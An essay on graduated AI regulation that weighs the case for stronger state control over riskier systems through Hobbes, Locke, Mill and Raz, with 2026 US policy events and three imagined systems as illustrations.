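# Graduated AI regulation and the case for stronger state authority over riskier systems

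## The claim that more dangerous AI justifies stronger state control

Graduated regulation makes legal duties, and the state's powers to enforce them, stricter as the regulated thing becomes more dangerous. Governments have applied it for decades to medicines, aircraft and industrial chemicals. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a few uses, places heavy duties on a larger group and places few or none on most systems. Each level is called a tier, and the measurable fact that moves a system or company into a stricter tier is called a trigger. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) attribute the appeal of this "risk-based approach" to regulators' desire to avoid stifling innovation more than necessary and to spend limited staff and money where the risk is highest.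 They contrast it with a rights-based approach, in which the same rules protect people whatever the presumed level of risk.

In 2026 the debate centered on whether a government may stop a company from releasing an AI model, and whether the answer depends on how dangerous the model is. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The government also turned to export controls that month. By July, according to CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

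Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is unusually explicit in supporting both graduated regulation and stronger state authority over riskier systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recounts that Anthropic had earlier backed only disclosure laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. He now wants the government to treat the most powerful models as it treats airliners, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. If models come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, he thinks harsher measures may be necessary. Amodei grades successive generations of a technology, whereas the AI Act grades systems that exist side by side. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected the essay to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own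 dominance. That motive would not make his reasoning false, but it is a good reason to check his factual claims with people who do not share it.

Others go further. By 30 November, Amodei himself wanted the government to be able to halt a model's development for a time, as well as its release, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

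### The argument in four premises

People who disagree this much about policy can still rely on the same reasoning. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The state may coerce people in order to prevent grave harm to others.
2. The graver the threat, the stronger this reason for coercion.
3. Regulators can tell dangerous AI systems apart from the rest in advance.
4. Stricter controls on those systems reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

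Therefore, the state may impose stricter controls on more dangerous AI systems. Premises 1 and 2 are moral claims, while 3 and 4 are largely factual, so someone who accepts the first two can still reject the policy by disputing the others.

Coercion, in premise 1, means making people comply by law, penalty or force. It includes fines and licence conditions as well as arrest and seizure. Hardly anyone denies that the state may coerce a person who is about to injure somebody. Applying the premise to AI extends it beyond that case in two ways. First, a developer who releases a model usually injures nobody directly, and any harm often comes through a stranger who misuses the model. Second, the state wants to act before anything has happened, which lawyers call ex ante control. Orwat and colleagues defend early action on the ground that people wronged by an automated decision often cannot see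 how the system reached it, so they cannot detect, prove or contest the wrong afterwards. They also argue that the state has a duty to protect fundamental rights, whereas premise 1 only permits it to act.

Premise 2 is about the strength of a reason, and a stronger reason can still be outweighed by other considerations. The premise also depends on what "graver" means. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If one technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and another is certain to kill a hundred, the expected toll is a hundred deaths in both cases. Yet many people would call the first threat graver because its worst outcome is so much worse. Calculating an expected toll also requires a probability, and advanced AI involves uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,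 Singer, et al., 2025) says that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, and that experts disagree on how probable this is.

Premise 3 requires that regulators can sort systems in advance. Testers can examine what a system can do (its capability) before release, but the harm it goes on to cause also depends on who obtains it, what they want and which safeguards stand in their way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed, because developers and governments change them by what they do. If he is right, two companies could hold equally capable models that pose very different risks, and a trigger based on capability alone would put both in the same tier.

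The set of frontier models also keeps changing. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025. Newer models overtook both within the year, whereas a statute may stand for decades. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but call them necessary. They advise lawmakers to provide for changing what a threshold measures, where needed, as well as updating the number.

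Premise 4 claims both that controls work and that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Amodei wants binding law but acknowledges that controls can fail. From Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules, he concludes that a list of requirements fixed too early will very likely direct 95% of the compliance effort to items that matter little, while omitting some of the largest risks. The 95% seems to be a figure of speech, not a measurement. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain the risk of waiting, since the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The drawbacks of controls include compliance work, delayed or lost benefits, and whatever officials may do with their new power.

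### Need, permission and the right to decide

Advocates of strict control often treat three separate conclusions as one. The practical conclusion is that strict control is needed because nothing milder will contain the danger. The moral conclusion is that strict control is permissible, so officials do no one an injustice by imposing it. The political conclusion is that a particular government has the right to impose it.

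Whether a measure is necessary, whether it is morally permissible, and whether a particular body has the authority to impose it are separate questions. If only constant inspection of every private computer could prevent a certain attack, inspection would be necessary for that purpose, but it might still be an intolerable intrusion. Even if a ban on releasing some model would wrong nobody, it does not follow that a foreign government may issue it, or a domestic agency whose statute gives it no such task. And a legislature with the authority to regulate AI can pass a licensing law that is unnecessary.

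Even if all four premises are true, they establish only the moral conclusion. To show that strict control is needed, an advocate must also show that disclosure or ordinary liability would leave too much danger in place, because premise 4 weighs strict control against its drawbacks, not against milder rules. (Permissibility may also depend on this, if people have a claim to the mildest control that works.) To show that a particular government has the right to decide, the advocate must say something about that government, because the premises refer only to "the state".

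Authority is a right to issue binding directives, as distinct from the power to enforce them. An armed gang can close a data centre, but it has no authority to do so, and the owner does no wrong by reopening. Legitimacy is the moral justification of a body's exercise of authority. Social scientists also use the word to mean that people accept a body. A government can have either without the other, and an opinion poll can show only whether people accept it.

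Events in the United States in 2026 show how far a government's power over AI can exceed its authority. President Trump's executive order of June ruled out any new mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models, according to the summary in Carahsoft's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Also in June, Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) judged that the government now had the power and the will to stop a model from spreading, but no clear answer about who should decide, on what evidence, or how the public would know that the decision was justified. Despite the order, by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

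Critics of state power object most strongly to this claim. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. His objection does not depend on how dangerous the models are. Amodei concedes part of the point. He would limit the power to block a release to four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and he wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

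### From disclosure to prohibition

"Stronger control" can mean many things. The main instruments range from mild to severe, and the more severe ones let a developer do less without the state's agreement.

- Disclosure: the developer must publish its safety procedures and test results, or hand them to an authority. It remains free to release what it likes.
- Incident reporting: the developer must tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Bommasani and colleagues value such reports because no safety policy prevents every harm, and because reports can reveal where existing regulators lack the power to act.
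- Audit: an outsider examines the system or the company. The outsider may be a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.
- Licence: the developer may not proceed until an authority agrees, and must then keep to the conditions.
- Suspension: an authority orders a halt to development, release or use for a time. Californian officials proposed an emergency power of this kind in November 2026, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.
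- Prohibition: nobody may build or use the thing at all.

The largest step is from audit to licence, and a law can blur the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require every frontier developer to submit to evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. Such a rule is legally an audit with a waiting period, though it resembles a licence, and its practical force depends on how many evaluators the agency can hire.

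Regulators usually attach several requirements to each tier. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of class I devices, such as elastic bandages, must register, label their products properly and meet general manufacturing rules, but most of these devices need no review before sale. Class II, which includes infusion pumps, adds special controls such as performance standards, and the maker must usually show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For a class III device, such as a replacement heart valve, the maker must give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness and wait for approval.

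Two details of the scheme are relevant to AI. A wholly new type of device starts in class III by default, until the FDA decides that lighter rules are enough, so a lack of knowledge is treated as a reason for caution. A low class also does not rule out a ban. Surgical gloves are in class I, but the FDA banned the powdered kind from 2017 because the powder injured patients. The analogy is weaker for general-purpose models because they have as many uses as customers can find, whereas the FDA can judge what may go wrong with a heart valve from its one intended use.

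### Three illustrative systems

Three imaginary systems show how differently the premises can fare.

The first is a tool that employers buy to rank job applications. It marks down people with gaps in their employment, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. No single rejection is a catastrophe, but Orwat and colleagues point out that such a system applies the same decision rules to everyone it assesses, so even a small bias can affect a large part of the population. Regulators can foresee the danger from how the tool is used, and its computing power is irrelevant. Disclosure and audits seem like natural remedies, and few people would consider suspending all work on similar tools.

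The second is a general frontier model with strong cyberattack capability, which can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Defenders want that capability as much as criminals do, so banning the model's release would also deny them a tool for fixing those flaws. Amodei argues that real models have reached this point, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof of a danger to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Stopping the release would not remove the danger, because, as Toner notes in Axios, people inside the company could misuse an unreleased model, or it could leak to adversaries. She would rather see regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models each company holds.

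The third is a small biological-design model. A university laboratory has trained it on genetic data to propose new proteins for vaccines, but with changed instructions it could help an expert make a virus more dangerous. It cannot write an essay or a computer program. Its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP) is far below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP above which the AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Amodei thinks severe biological risks could be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe may be far larger. But his June proposal requires tests only of models above a compute threshold, so it would not require testing this one.

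## Hobbes, Locke and Mill on protection and the limits of power

Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and John Stuart Mill all held that the state may coerce people to prevent grave harm to others, which is the first premise of the case for graduated regulation. They less clearly support the second premise, that a graver threat gives the state a stronger reason to coerce. A defender of graduated regulation has to show that each increase in danger permits somewhat more control. Hobbes's argument supports a single jump in state power rather than a gradual increase. Locke's allows state power to grow with the danger, but only within fixed limits. Mill is mostly concerned with which instrument the state should use.

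### Hobbes: protection and undivided power

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as the English civil wars were ending, and asked readers to imagine life without government. In chapter 13, he argues that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others. Nobody can feel safe, so striking first is reasonable even for someone who would be content to live quietly. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days without fighting, because he defines war as lasting until people have some assurance of peace.

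Promises of good behaviour do not end the state of war, because unenforced promises give no security. Hobbes's remedy, in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth", is for everyone to agree with everyone else to give up the right of governing themselves to one person or assembly, the sovereign, and to accept its acts as their own. He rejects a temporary union, because people who unite for a single battle or war will fall out again once the common enemy has gone or some of them start to regard him as a friend.

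Hobbes derives the sovereign's powers from the principle that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, and the sovereign's end is peace and defence. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he therefore makes the sovereign the judge of what threatens peace and of what to do about it, both "beforehand" and after peace has broken down. One of these powers is to have books examined before publication, which is a clear form of ex ante control. Hobbes also thinks the main powers are useless if they are separated. A sovereign who gives away the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody will carry out their judgments. Subjects also cannot accuse the sovereign of breaking the founding agreement, because they made it with one another and the sovereign promised them nothing.

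According to chapter 21 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, "Of the Liberty of Subjects", subjects must obey the sovereign only as long as it has the power to protect them. They also keep a few liberties that they cannot give up by any agreement. For example, a man may resist those who come to kill him, even if a court has justly condemned him.

For Hobbes, therefore, authority has a threshold. A sovereign that can protect people has complete authority over them, and a worse threat cannot add to it. Hobbes says that the number of people needed for security depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear", so a stronger enemy calls for a larger force, but the sovereign's rights stay the same. The subject's duty to fight does grow with the danger. A conscript may refuse in many cases, for instance if he sends an able substitute, but nobody may refuse when the country's defence requires everyone who can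 bear arms. This greater duty does not expand the sovereign's rights, which already included punishing the conscript's refusal with death.

A Hobbesian government could adopt tiers if it found them useful. In Hobbes's view, most liberties depend on the silence of the law, and the sovereign can vary them by place and time as it thinks convenient. Such a government might license frontier models and ignore tools that rank job applications, simply because this was the easiest way to keep the peace. If officials moved one of those tools into the strictest tier the next day, its maker would have no ground for complaint. Hobbes lets subjects sue the sovereign under an existing law, but not over an act that rests on the sovereign's power alone. The protections that Amodei wants against favouritism and arbitrary decisions would last only as long as the government chose to grant them.

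If the duty to obey depends on the power to protect, a technology that overwhelms the state's defences would also weaken the state's authority. One successful cyberattack would hardly end a government's power to protect its people, but Hobbes does not explain how to treat a partial failure. His theory has no room for a government with authority in one field and none in another, an idea that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later developed.

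Hobbes expected readers to object that life under unlimited power would be miserable. He replied that the worst any government can do to its people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the horrors of civil war. This is a factual comparison, and it is very hard to accept as a general rule after twentieth-century governments killed millions of their own subjects. Without it, the case for leaving the sovereign's power unlimited largely fails, even if Hobbes is right that people need some common power.

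### The assurance problem among AI companies

Hobbes's explanation of why people need a common power is easier to apply to AI than his view of how far that power extends. In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he says that a person who is modest and keeps every promise where nobody else does becomes "a prey to others". He adds that someone who has good assurance that others will keep the rules, but breaks them anyway, is seeking war. Restraint is reasonable for each person only if the others will show it too, a difficulty now called the assurance problem.

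Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each choose between restraint (say, delaying a model until its safeguards are ready) and racing ahead. The table gives invented values for A, and B's values are symmetric.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 1 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2. If falling behind would ruin the company, so that the 1 in the table becomes −5, *p* must exceed 7/8. A company with more to lose by falling behind therefore needs to be much surer that its rival will restrain itself, although it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

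If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, so trust will not help. The remedy is a penalty, which with these numbers must lower the payoff from racing by more than 1. Hobbes states the same rule when he calls for a punishment "greater than the benefit" of breaking the agreement.

Whether companies face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma affects how severe regulation needs to be. Companies that face an assurance problem might need only reliable information about one another, which disclosure and audits can supply. In a prisoner's dilemma, an authority must be able to fine them or withdraw their licences.

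The evidence from 2026 clearly supports only part of the Hobbesian account. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Hobbes would expect a modest person among immodest ones to behave this way. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to hold back alone, so we cannot tell from the decision which problem Anthropic faced.

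A letter from AI company employees in July and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September then asked for common restraint. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This exchange looks more like an assurance problem, since one company moved first and a rival promised to follow. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and a company that intended to race could safely say it would stop if everyone else did. An offer of common restraint that required a large sacrifice would be the real test.

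There are also reasons to doubt that AI companies resemble people in Hobbes's state of nature. They already live under a common power, which can enforce contracts between them and punish fraud or theft. If they race, they do so mostly because the law is silent on the matter. What they lack is a particular rule, and an ordinary legislature can pass one without any of the unlimited powers that Hobbes gave the sovereign. (Competition law may make it risky for the companies to agree on limits privately, which is another reason to involve the legislature.)

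Hobbes's fighters mainly endanger one another, but a reckless AI company may endanger millions of people who have no part in the race. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* gives the example of a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack costing $5 trillion. Anthropic, which the essay values at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the $4.2 trillion it couldn't pay. Even companies that trusted one another completely might therefore take less care than the public would want.

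The analogy fits states better. Hobbes describes sovereigns as standing in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and no common power stands over them. A national licensing law can assure a company that its domestic rivals will wait, but not that its foreign rivals will. Yet Hobbes did not conclude that the world needs a single sovereign. He thought the rivalry of states causes less misery than the rivalry of individuals because a state behind its defences can still protect its subjects' work, an argument that holds only to the extent that those defences work.

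Hobbes also leaves some room for agreements without an enforcer. He answers "the fool", who thinks it rational to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him, by arguing that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that allies will not knowingly keep a cheat. He limits this reply to cases where the other side has already kept its promise or some power can enforce the agreement. Governments could meet the first condition by dividing an AI agreement into small steps and checking that each has been carried out before taking the next, although this works badly if a single breach could give the cheat a decisive lead.

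### Locke: a power limited by its purpose

Hobbes insists that nobody is fit to judge his own case, and that a judge who stands to profit from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe. Yet he makes the sovereign the judge of its own needs. Locke finds this absurd, writing that people who feared polecats and foxes would not think it safe to be devoured by lions.

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) defines political power as a right to make laws, with penalties up to death, "only for the public good". Like Hobbes, Locke begins with insecurity. In chapter 9 he says that without a government, people's lives, liberty and possessions, which he together calls property, are very unsafe because most of their neighbours do not strictly observe justice. People lack a settled law, an impartial judge and enough force to carry out the judgment. They create a government to supply these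 things, so its power extends no further than the common good.

In chapter 11 Locke argues that even a supreme legislature must govern by published, standing laws instead of improvised decrees. It may not take people's property without the consent of the majority or their representatives, and it may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else. It also cannot have arbitrary power over people's lives, because nobody has such power over himself to transfer. Chapter 13 describes the legislature's power as a trust, which legislators forfeit if they plainly neglect or oppose its purpose. In chapter 19 Locke argues that the people then have the right to replace them.

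Locke uses the army to illustrate the limits of power. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may have him put to death for deserting his post, but neither may take a penny of the soldier's money. Commanders have their power because absolute obedience in battle is necessary to preserve everyone else, and taking the soldier's money does not serve that purpose.

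One can draw from this example a general rule that authority rises with danger, though Locke does not state one. The purpose of the power stays the same, but as the danger grows, more things become necessary for that purpose, so the government may do more. However large the danger becomes, the government gains no right to do things unrelated to that purpose. A frontier model that can break into banks might justify an order suspending its release. An official could not use the same order to make the developer change the model's answers about politics, because those answers, like the soldier's penny, are unrelated to the purpose of the power.

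The requirement of published laws is just as firm in ordinary circumstances. The unpublished framework that Conner described would fail it, even if every official were right about the danger. (Locke does let the executive act without the law, and even against it, when the public good demands, a power that he calls prerogative.)

Locke's limits on government are hard to enforce by the means he offers. He says that the people must judge whether a government has betrayed its trust and that their final remedy is resistance, though he expects them to put up with many mistakes before they rebel. A company that has wrongly lost permission to release a model needs a court that can rule quickly.

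A court did step in when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026) recounts in *Locke, Meet Claude* that the company had refused to let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation after finding evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

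Frazier, a legal scholar, uses Locke to argue for much tighter limits on government. Locke held that a person who mixes labour with something in the common stock makes it his own. People increasingly shape AI tools to fit their work and values, so Frazier thinks that personalised AI will come to deserve protection as property, and that the government should have to justify any interference. He accepts that regulation can be legitimate, but objects to rules that are made before there is evidence to support them, block a technology before anyone understands its benefits, or shield powerful firms from competition.

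The property argument is weaker than it may seem. Locke's definition of political power includes "regulating and preserving" property, so calling something property does not exempt it from regulation. The people whom a dangerous model threatens also have property in Locke's broad sense, which includes their lives. The argument from labour applies better to an assistant that somebody has spent months customising than to the underlying frontier model, which a company trained on other people's writing.

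Frazier's demand for evidence before regulation is more serious, but Locke's own view of prevention is mixed. In chapter 19 he says that people may act to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because relief comes too late once they are enslaved. The same reasoning can also apply both to an irreversible catastrophe and to a government that is gathering too much control over AI.

*Before Leviathan Wakes* argues that the state should manage catastrophic AI risks because defence is a central reason for having a state, although its author opposes almost all AI regulation. The author also fears that national-security officials will try to keep advanced AI for themselves, and thinks that libertarians who deny the risks will lose any chance of limiting the official response. The paper proposes placing private institutions between the state and the AI companies. Locke would probably approve of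 defining the government's task so narrowly, but he would want to know who could remove the private supervisors if they betrayed their trust.

### The social contract applied to AI

Hobbes and Locke both belong to the social contract tradition, which explains political authority through an agreement among the governed. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) assess AI governance against five theories from this tradition, those of Hobbes, Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. They compare the theories on three forms of legitimacy (following proper procedures, meeting moral standards, and being recognised by the public) and three kinds of consent (explicit, tacit and hypothetical). They find that current AI governance falls short under every theory, though for different reasons. Locke's theory infers tacit consent when people stay and use what the state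 provides, but this inference is weak when few people can avoid public services that run on AI.

Most of their examples concern governments that use AI on citizens, in welfare or policing, whereas graduated regulation concerns governments that control AI developers. Some of the reasoning applies here too. People who never use a frontier model can still suffer from an attack carried out with it, and they cannot opt out of that danger. This supports giving them a say through public institutions, but it does not show that stricter control becomes legitimate as the danger rises, because the size of the threat does not make any of the criteria in the comparison easier or harder to satisfy.

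Chung and Schiff recommend combining the five theories, taking clear responsibility for decisions from Hobbes, the reversibility of decisions that affect rights from Locke, and public participation, fairness and safeguards against coercion from the other three. Each item is sensible by itself, but the Hobbesian one fits its source poorly. They want a named authority that is legally accountable, whereas Hobbes's theory identifies who decides but holds that no subject may justly accuse or punish the sovereign.

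They also define "subjective legitimacy" in two ways, first as citizens' belief that a system of authority is justified and later as the justification itself. They then suggest tracking it through surveys and public consultation, which can measure only the belief.

### Mill: choosing the instrument

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill said that society does not rest on a contract. He argued that society may coerce a person to prevent harm to others, but not merely for that person's own good. Chapter 5 applies this principle to the sale of poisons, which raises the same difficulty as a frontier model with strong cyberattack capability. Some people will use the product to commit a crime and others for something useful, and the seller cannot always tell them apart.

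Mill says that if people only ever used poison for murder, the state would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. Since poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, he considers milder measures. He accepts a compulsory warning label, because no buyer can want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. He thinks requiring a medical certificate for every purchase goes too far, because it would always make poison more expensive for honest buyers and sometimes make it impossible to get. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the stated purpose. The law might also require a witness when there is no prescription. This would hinder honest buyers very little while making it much harder for poisoners to escape detection.

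In this example, Mill's choice of measure depends on how many legitimate uses the product has, how much each measure would burden them, and how well it would hinder crime. Courts now ask similar questions under the name of proportionality. The severity of the harm matters surprisingly little to the choice, since murder is equally grave whether the shop keeps a register or demands a certificate. Mill also says that such restrictions are objectionable because they limit the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. By this reasoning, an AI company could not object to a restriction because of its own lost sales, but a hospital that needed the restricted model to find flaws in its software would have a good argument.

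The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers verify who their customers are and record why they want access to dangerous capabilities. But a developer can record far more than a Victorian chemist could. A log of every question a customer asks a model is much more intrusive than one line in a book of poison sales, so a modern register could itself seriously threaten liberty.

Mill accepted some licensing of pubs. He thought the state could restrict the sale of alcohol for drinking on the premises to people of good character, and could withdraw a licence if the pub repeatedly caused breaches of the peace. He rejected limits on the number of pubs that were meant to make alcohol harder to get. He also thought that a person convicted of violence while drunk could face a special penalty for getting drunk again, although the law should ordinarily not punish drunkenness. A regulator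 who followed this model would put a company into a stricter tier because of its record, rather than because of the size or capability of what it builds.

Writers often cite Mill's other example against acting on mere risk. If an official sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. This hardly infringes his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the fall is only a danger and not a certainty, the official should warn him and let him decide (unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect), because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

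That reasoning depends on the walker risking his own life. It also applies to a customer who knowingly lets an unreliable AI program manage his savings, but not to a developer whose model might help a stranger attack a hospital, because the patients have not chosen the risk and the developer has no right to accept it for them. Mill says in chapter 4 that a "definite risk" of damage to other people is enough to take an action outside the sphere of liberty. He gives no probability at which a risk becomes definite, so his test cannot settle disputes over speculative dangers from AI. But the bridge example does not support the view that a government must wait until such a danger is certain before acting.

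Mill was nonetheless very wary of prevention. The state has an undisputed right to take precautions against crime, he wrote, but it can abuse this power far more easily than the power to punish, because almost anything people are free to do could fairly be described as making some crime easier. General-purpose AI is an extreme case, because a model that writes programs, explains chemistry and drafts letters helps with nearly every lawful activity and a great many crimes. An official who wanted to restrict it could always find a plausible reason.

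Another weakness of the poison register, which Mill had no reason to consider, is that it works mainly by making criminals afraid of getting caught. It would do little to stop an attacker who is willing to die or lives beyond the reach of the police, and knowing who started an epidemic is of limited use once it has begun. A register would fail entirely for a biological-design model that anyone could download and copy. If the register no longer hinders the crime, Mill's own test supports a stronger measure, such as requiring a licence to hold the model, provided that vaccine researchers can still get access without undue burden.

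## Whether legitimate authority comes in degrees

Mill's reasoning can support requiring a licence for a dangerous biological-design model, but it doesn't settle who has the right to issue one. Hobbes would have given that right, and nearly every other, to any sovereign able to protect its subjects. Joseph Raz thought that authority is much less uniform. A government might have it over how fast people drive but not over which careers they choose, and over one person but not another. If he was right, a government that wants stricter powers over more dangerous AI has to establish its authority separately at each tier.

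### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks why anyone ought to submit their will to someone else's. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls Raz's answer the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

The problem is hard because obeying an order means setting aside your own judgment. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) contrasts orders with requests. If a friend asks for help with the groceries, you weigh the request against whatever else you have to do. When a mother orders her son to wash the dishes, she intends the order to replace his own judgment about whether to wash them or play tennis.

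Raz calls his theory the service conception because he thinks authorities exist to serve the people they direct. It has four parts.

Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator, for instance, should decide a dispute on the merits of each side's case. Kirby notes that Raz treats reasons as facts, which generally hold whether or not anyone believes them. This makes a reason different from a desire. An AI company has a reason not to help strangers attack a hospital even if its managers have never thought about it, so a regulator that acts on this reason is, oddly, serving the company.

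According to the normal justification thesis, the core of the theory, an authority is legitimate for you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by accepting its directives as binding than by working out what to do yourself. Hershovitz gives the example of Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine. He will probably choose a better drug by doing what his doctor says, so the doctor has authority over him on that matter. An authority need not know more than the people it directs. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, provided they all choose the same one, so a body that can enforce either rule may have authority over drivers.

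The independence condition is an exception for matters on which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Officials might choose better careers for some people than those people would choose for themselves, but Raz still thinks it would be illegitimate for officials to make that choice.

Finally, under the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons for acting rather than simply adding another. Raz compares it to a court's final judgment, after which the parties can no longer rely on their original claims. They may still think the court was wrong, and say so, but they must not act on that opinion. Clearly mistaken orders might not bind anyone, but orders with ordinary mistakes do, because people who re-examined every order would be relying on their own judgment again and lose the benefit of having an authority.

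### Authority over one matter but not another

Under the normal justification thesis, an authority's legitimacy depends on how its judgment compares with one person's on a particular matter, so it can vary by person and by matter. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls such authority "piecemeal" and repeats Raz's example of a pharmacologist who may know more than the legislature about which drugs are safe. She therefore does better to rely on her own judgment when she considers taking an illegal drug for a rare condition, but she should defer to the law on traffic or tax like everyone else.

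In this theory, authority varies in extent but not in strength. A government can have authority over more or fewer people and activities, but on any single matter its directive either replaces a person's judgment or does not. The question of whether a state has authority over AI is therefore too broad, as the three imaginary systems show.

The tool that ranks job applications marks down people with gaps in their employment, which can put mothers at an unfair disadvantage. An employer has a reason to avoid this, but it sees only its own applicants, who may be too few to reveal a pattern. A regulator that collects audits from hundreds of employers can see the pattern without deep knowledge of the software. Employers also have a fairly weak claim to decide this for themselves. The state's authority to require audits therefore seems secure, even though this danger is the least dramatic of the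 three.

The independence condition is much easier to meet for the frontier model that can carry out cyberattacks, because the model endangers third parties. People may take risks with their own careers, but a company has no comparable claim to decide how much risk a hospital should bear. If the companies face the assurance problem that Hobbes described, the state can also coordinate them through a common rule that lets all of them do what they already have reason to do, even if every company understands the models better than the regulator does.

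Quigley argues that a legitimate authority must have some claim to know better, as well as the ability to coordinate people. A tyranny can coordinate people through fear, and citizens can freely coordinate on evil ends. This requirement seems too strict for a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but it is largely right for AI. Officials need little technical knowledge to enforce a common earliest release date for models, but they need a great deal to decide which models the rule should cover.

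The university scientists who built the small biological-design model probably know more than any official about what it can design, but they are unlikely to know who has been trying to obtain a virus. A government with intelligence services may know this. The state could therefore have authority over who receives a copy of the model, and much less over how the laboratory conducts its vaccine research.

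### When the company knows more than the regulator

Raz's theory has an awkward consequence for graduated regulation. Let *c* be the probability that a company decides wrongly whether to release a model, *r* the probability that the regulator does, and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. (This simplifies matters, since blocking a safe model and releasing a dangerous one rarely cost the same.) By following the regulator, the company reduces the expected loss by

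(*c* − *r*) × *L*.

If the company errs 15% of the time and the regulator 10%, obeying the regulator reduces the expected loss by 5% of *L*. If the error rates are reversed, obedience increases the expected loss by the same amount. Both effects grow with the danger, so a larger threat makes it more important to follow whichever of the two judges better, but it isn't evidence that the regulator does.

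The regulator may also be weakest when dealing with the most dangerous systems. Many people understand an ordinary ranking tool, but the staff who trained a new frontier model have studied it for months, while an outside tester may have had it for a few weeks. If *r* rises faster than *c* as models become more advanced, the state's legitimacy could fall as the danger rises, unless its competence rises too. On this view, hiring good testers and giving them enough access is both a practical necessity and a condition of the state's right to regulate.

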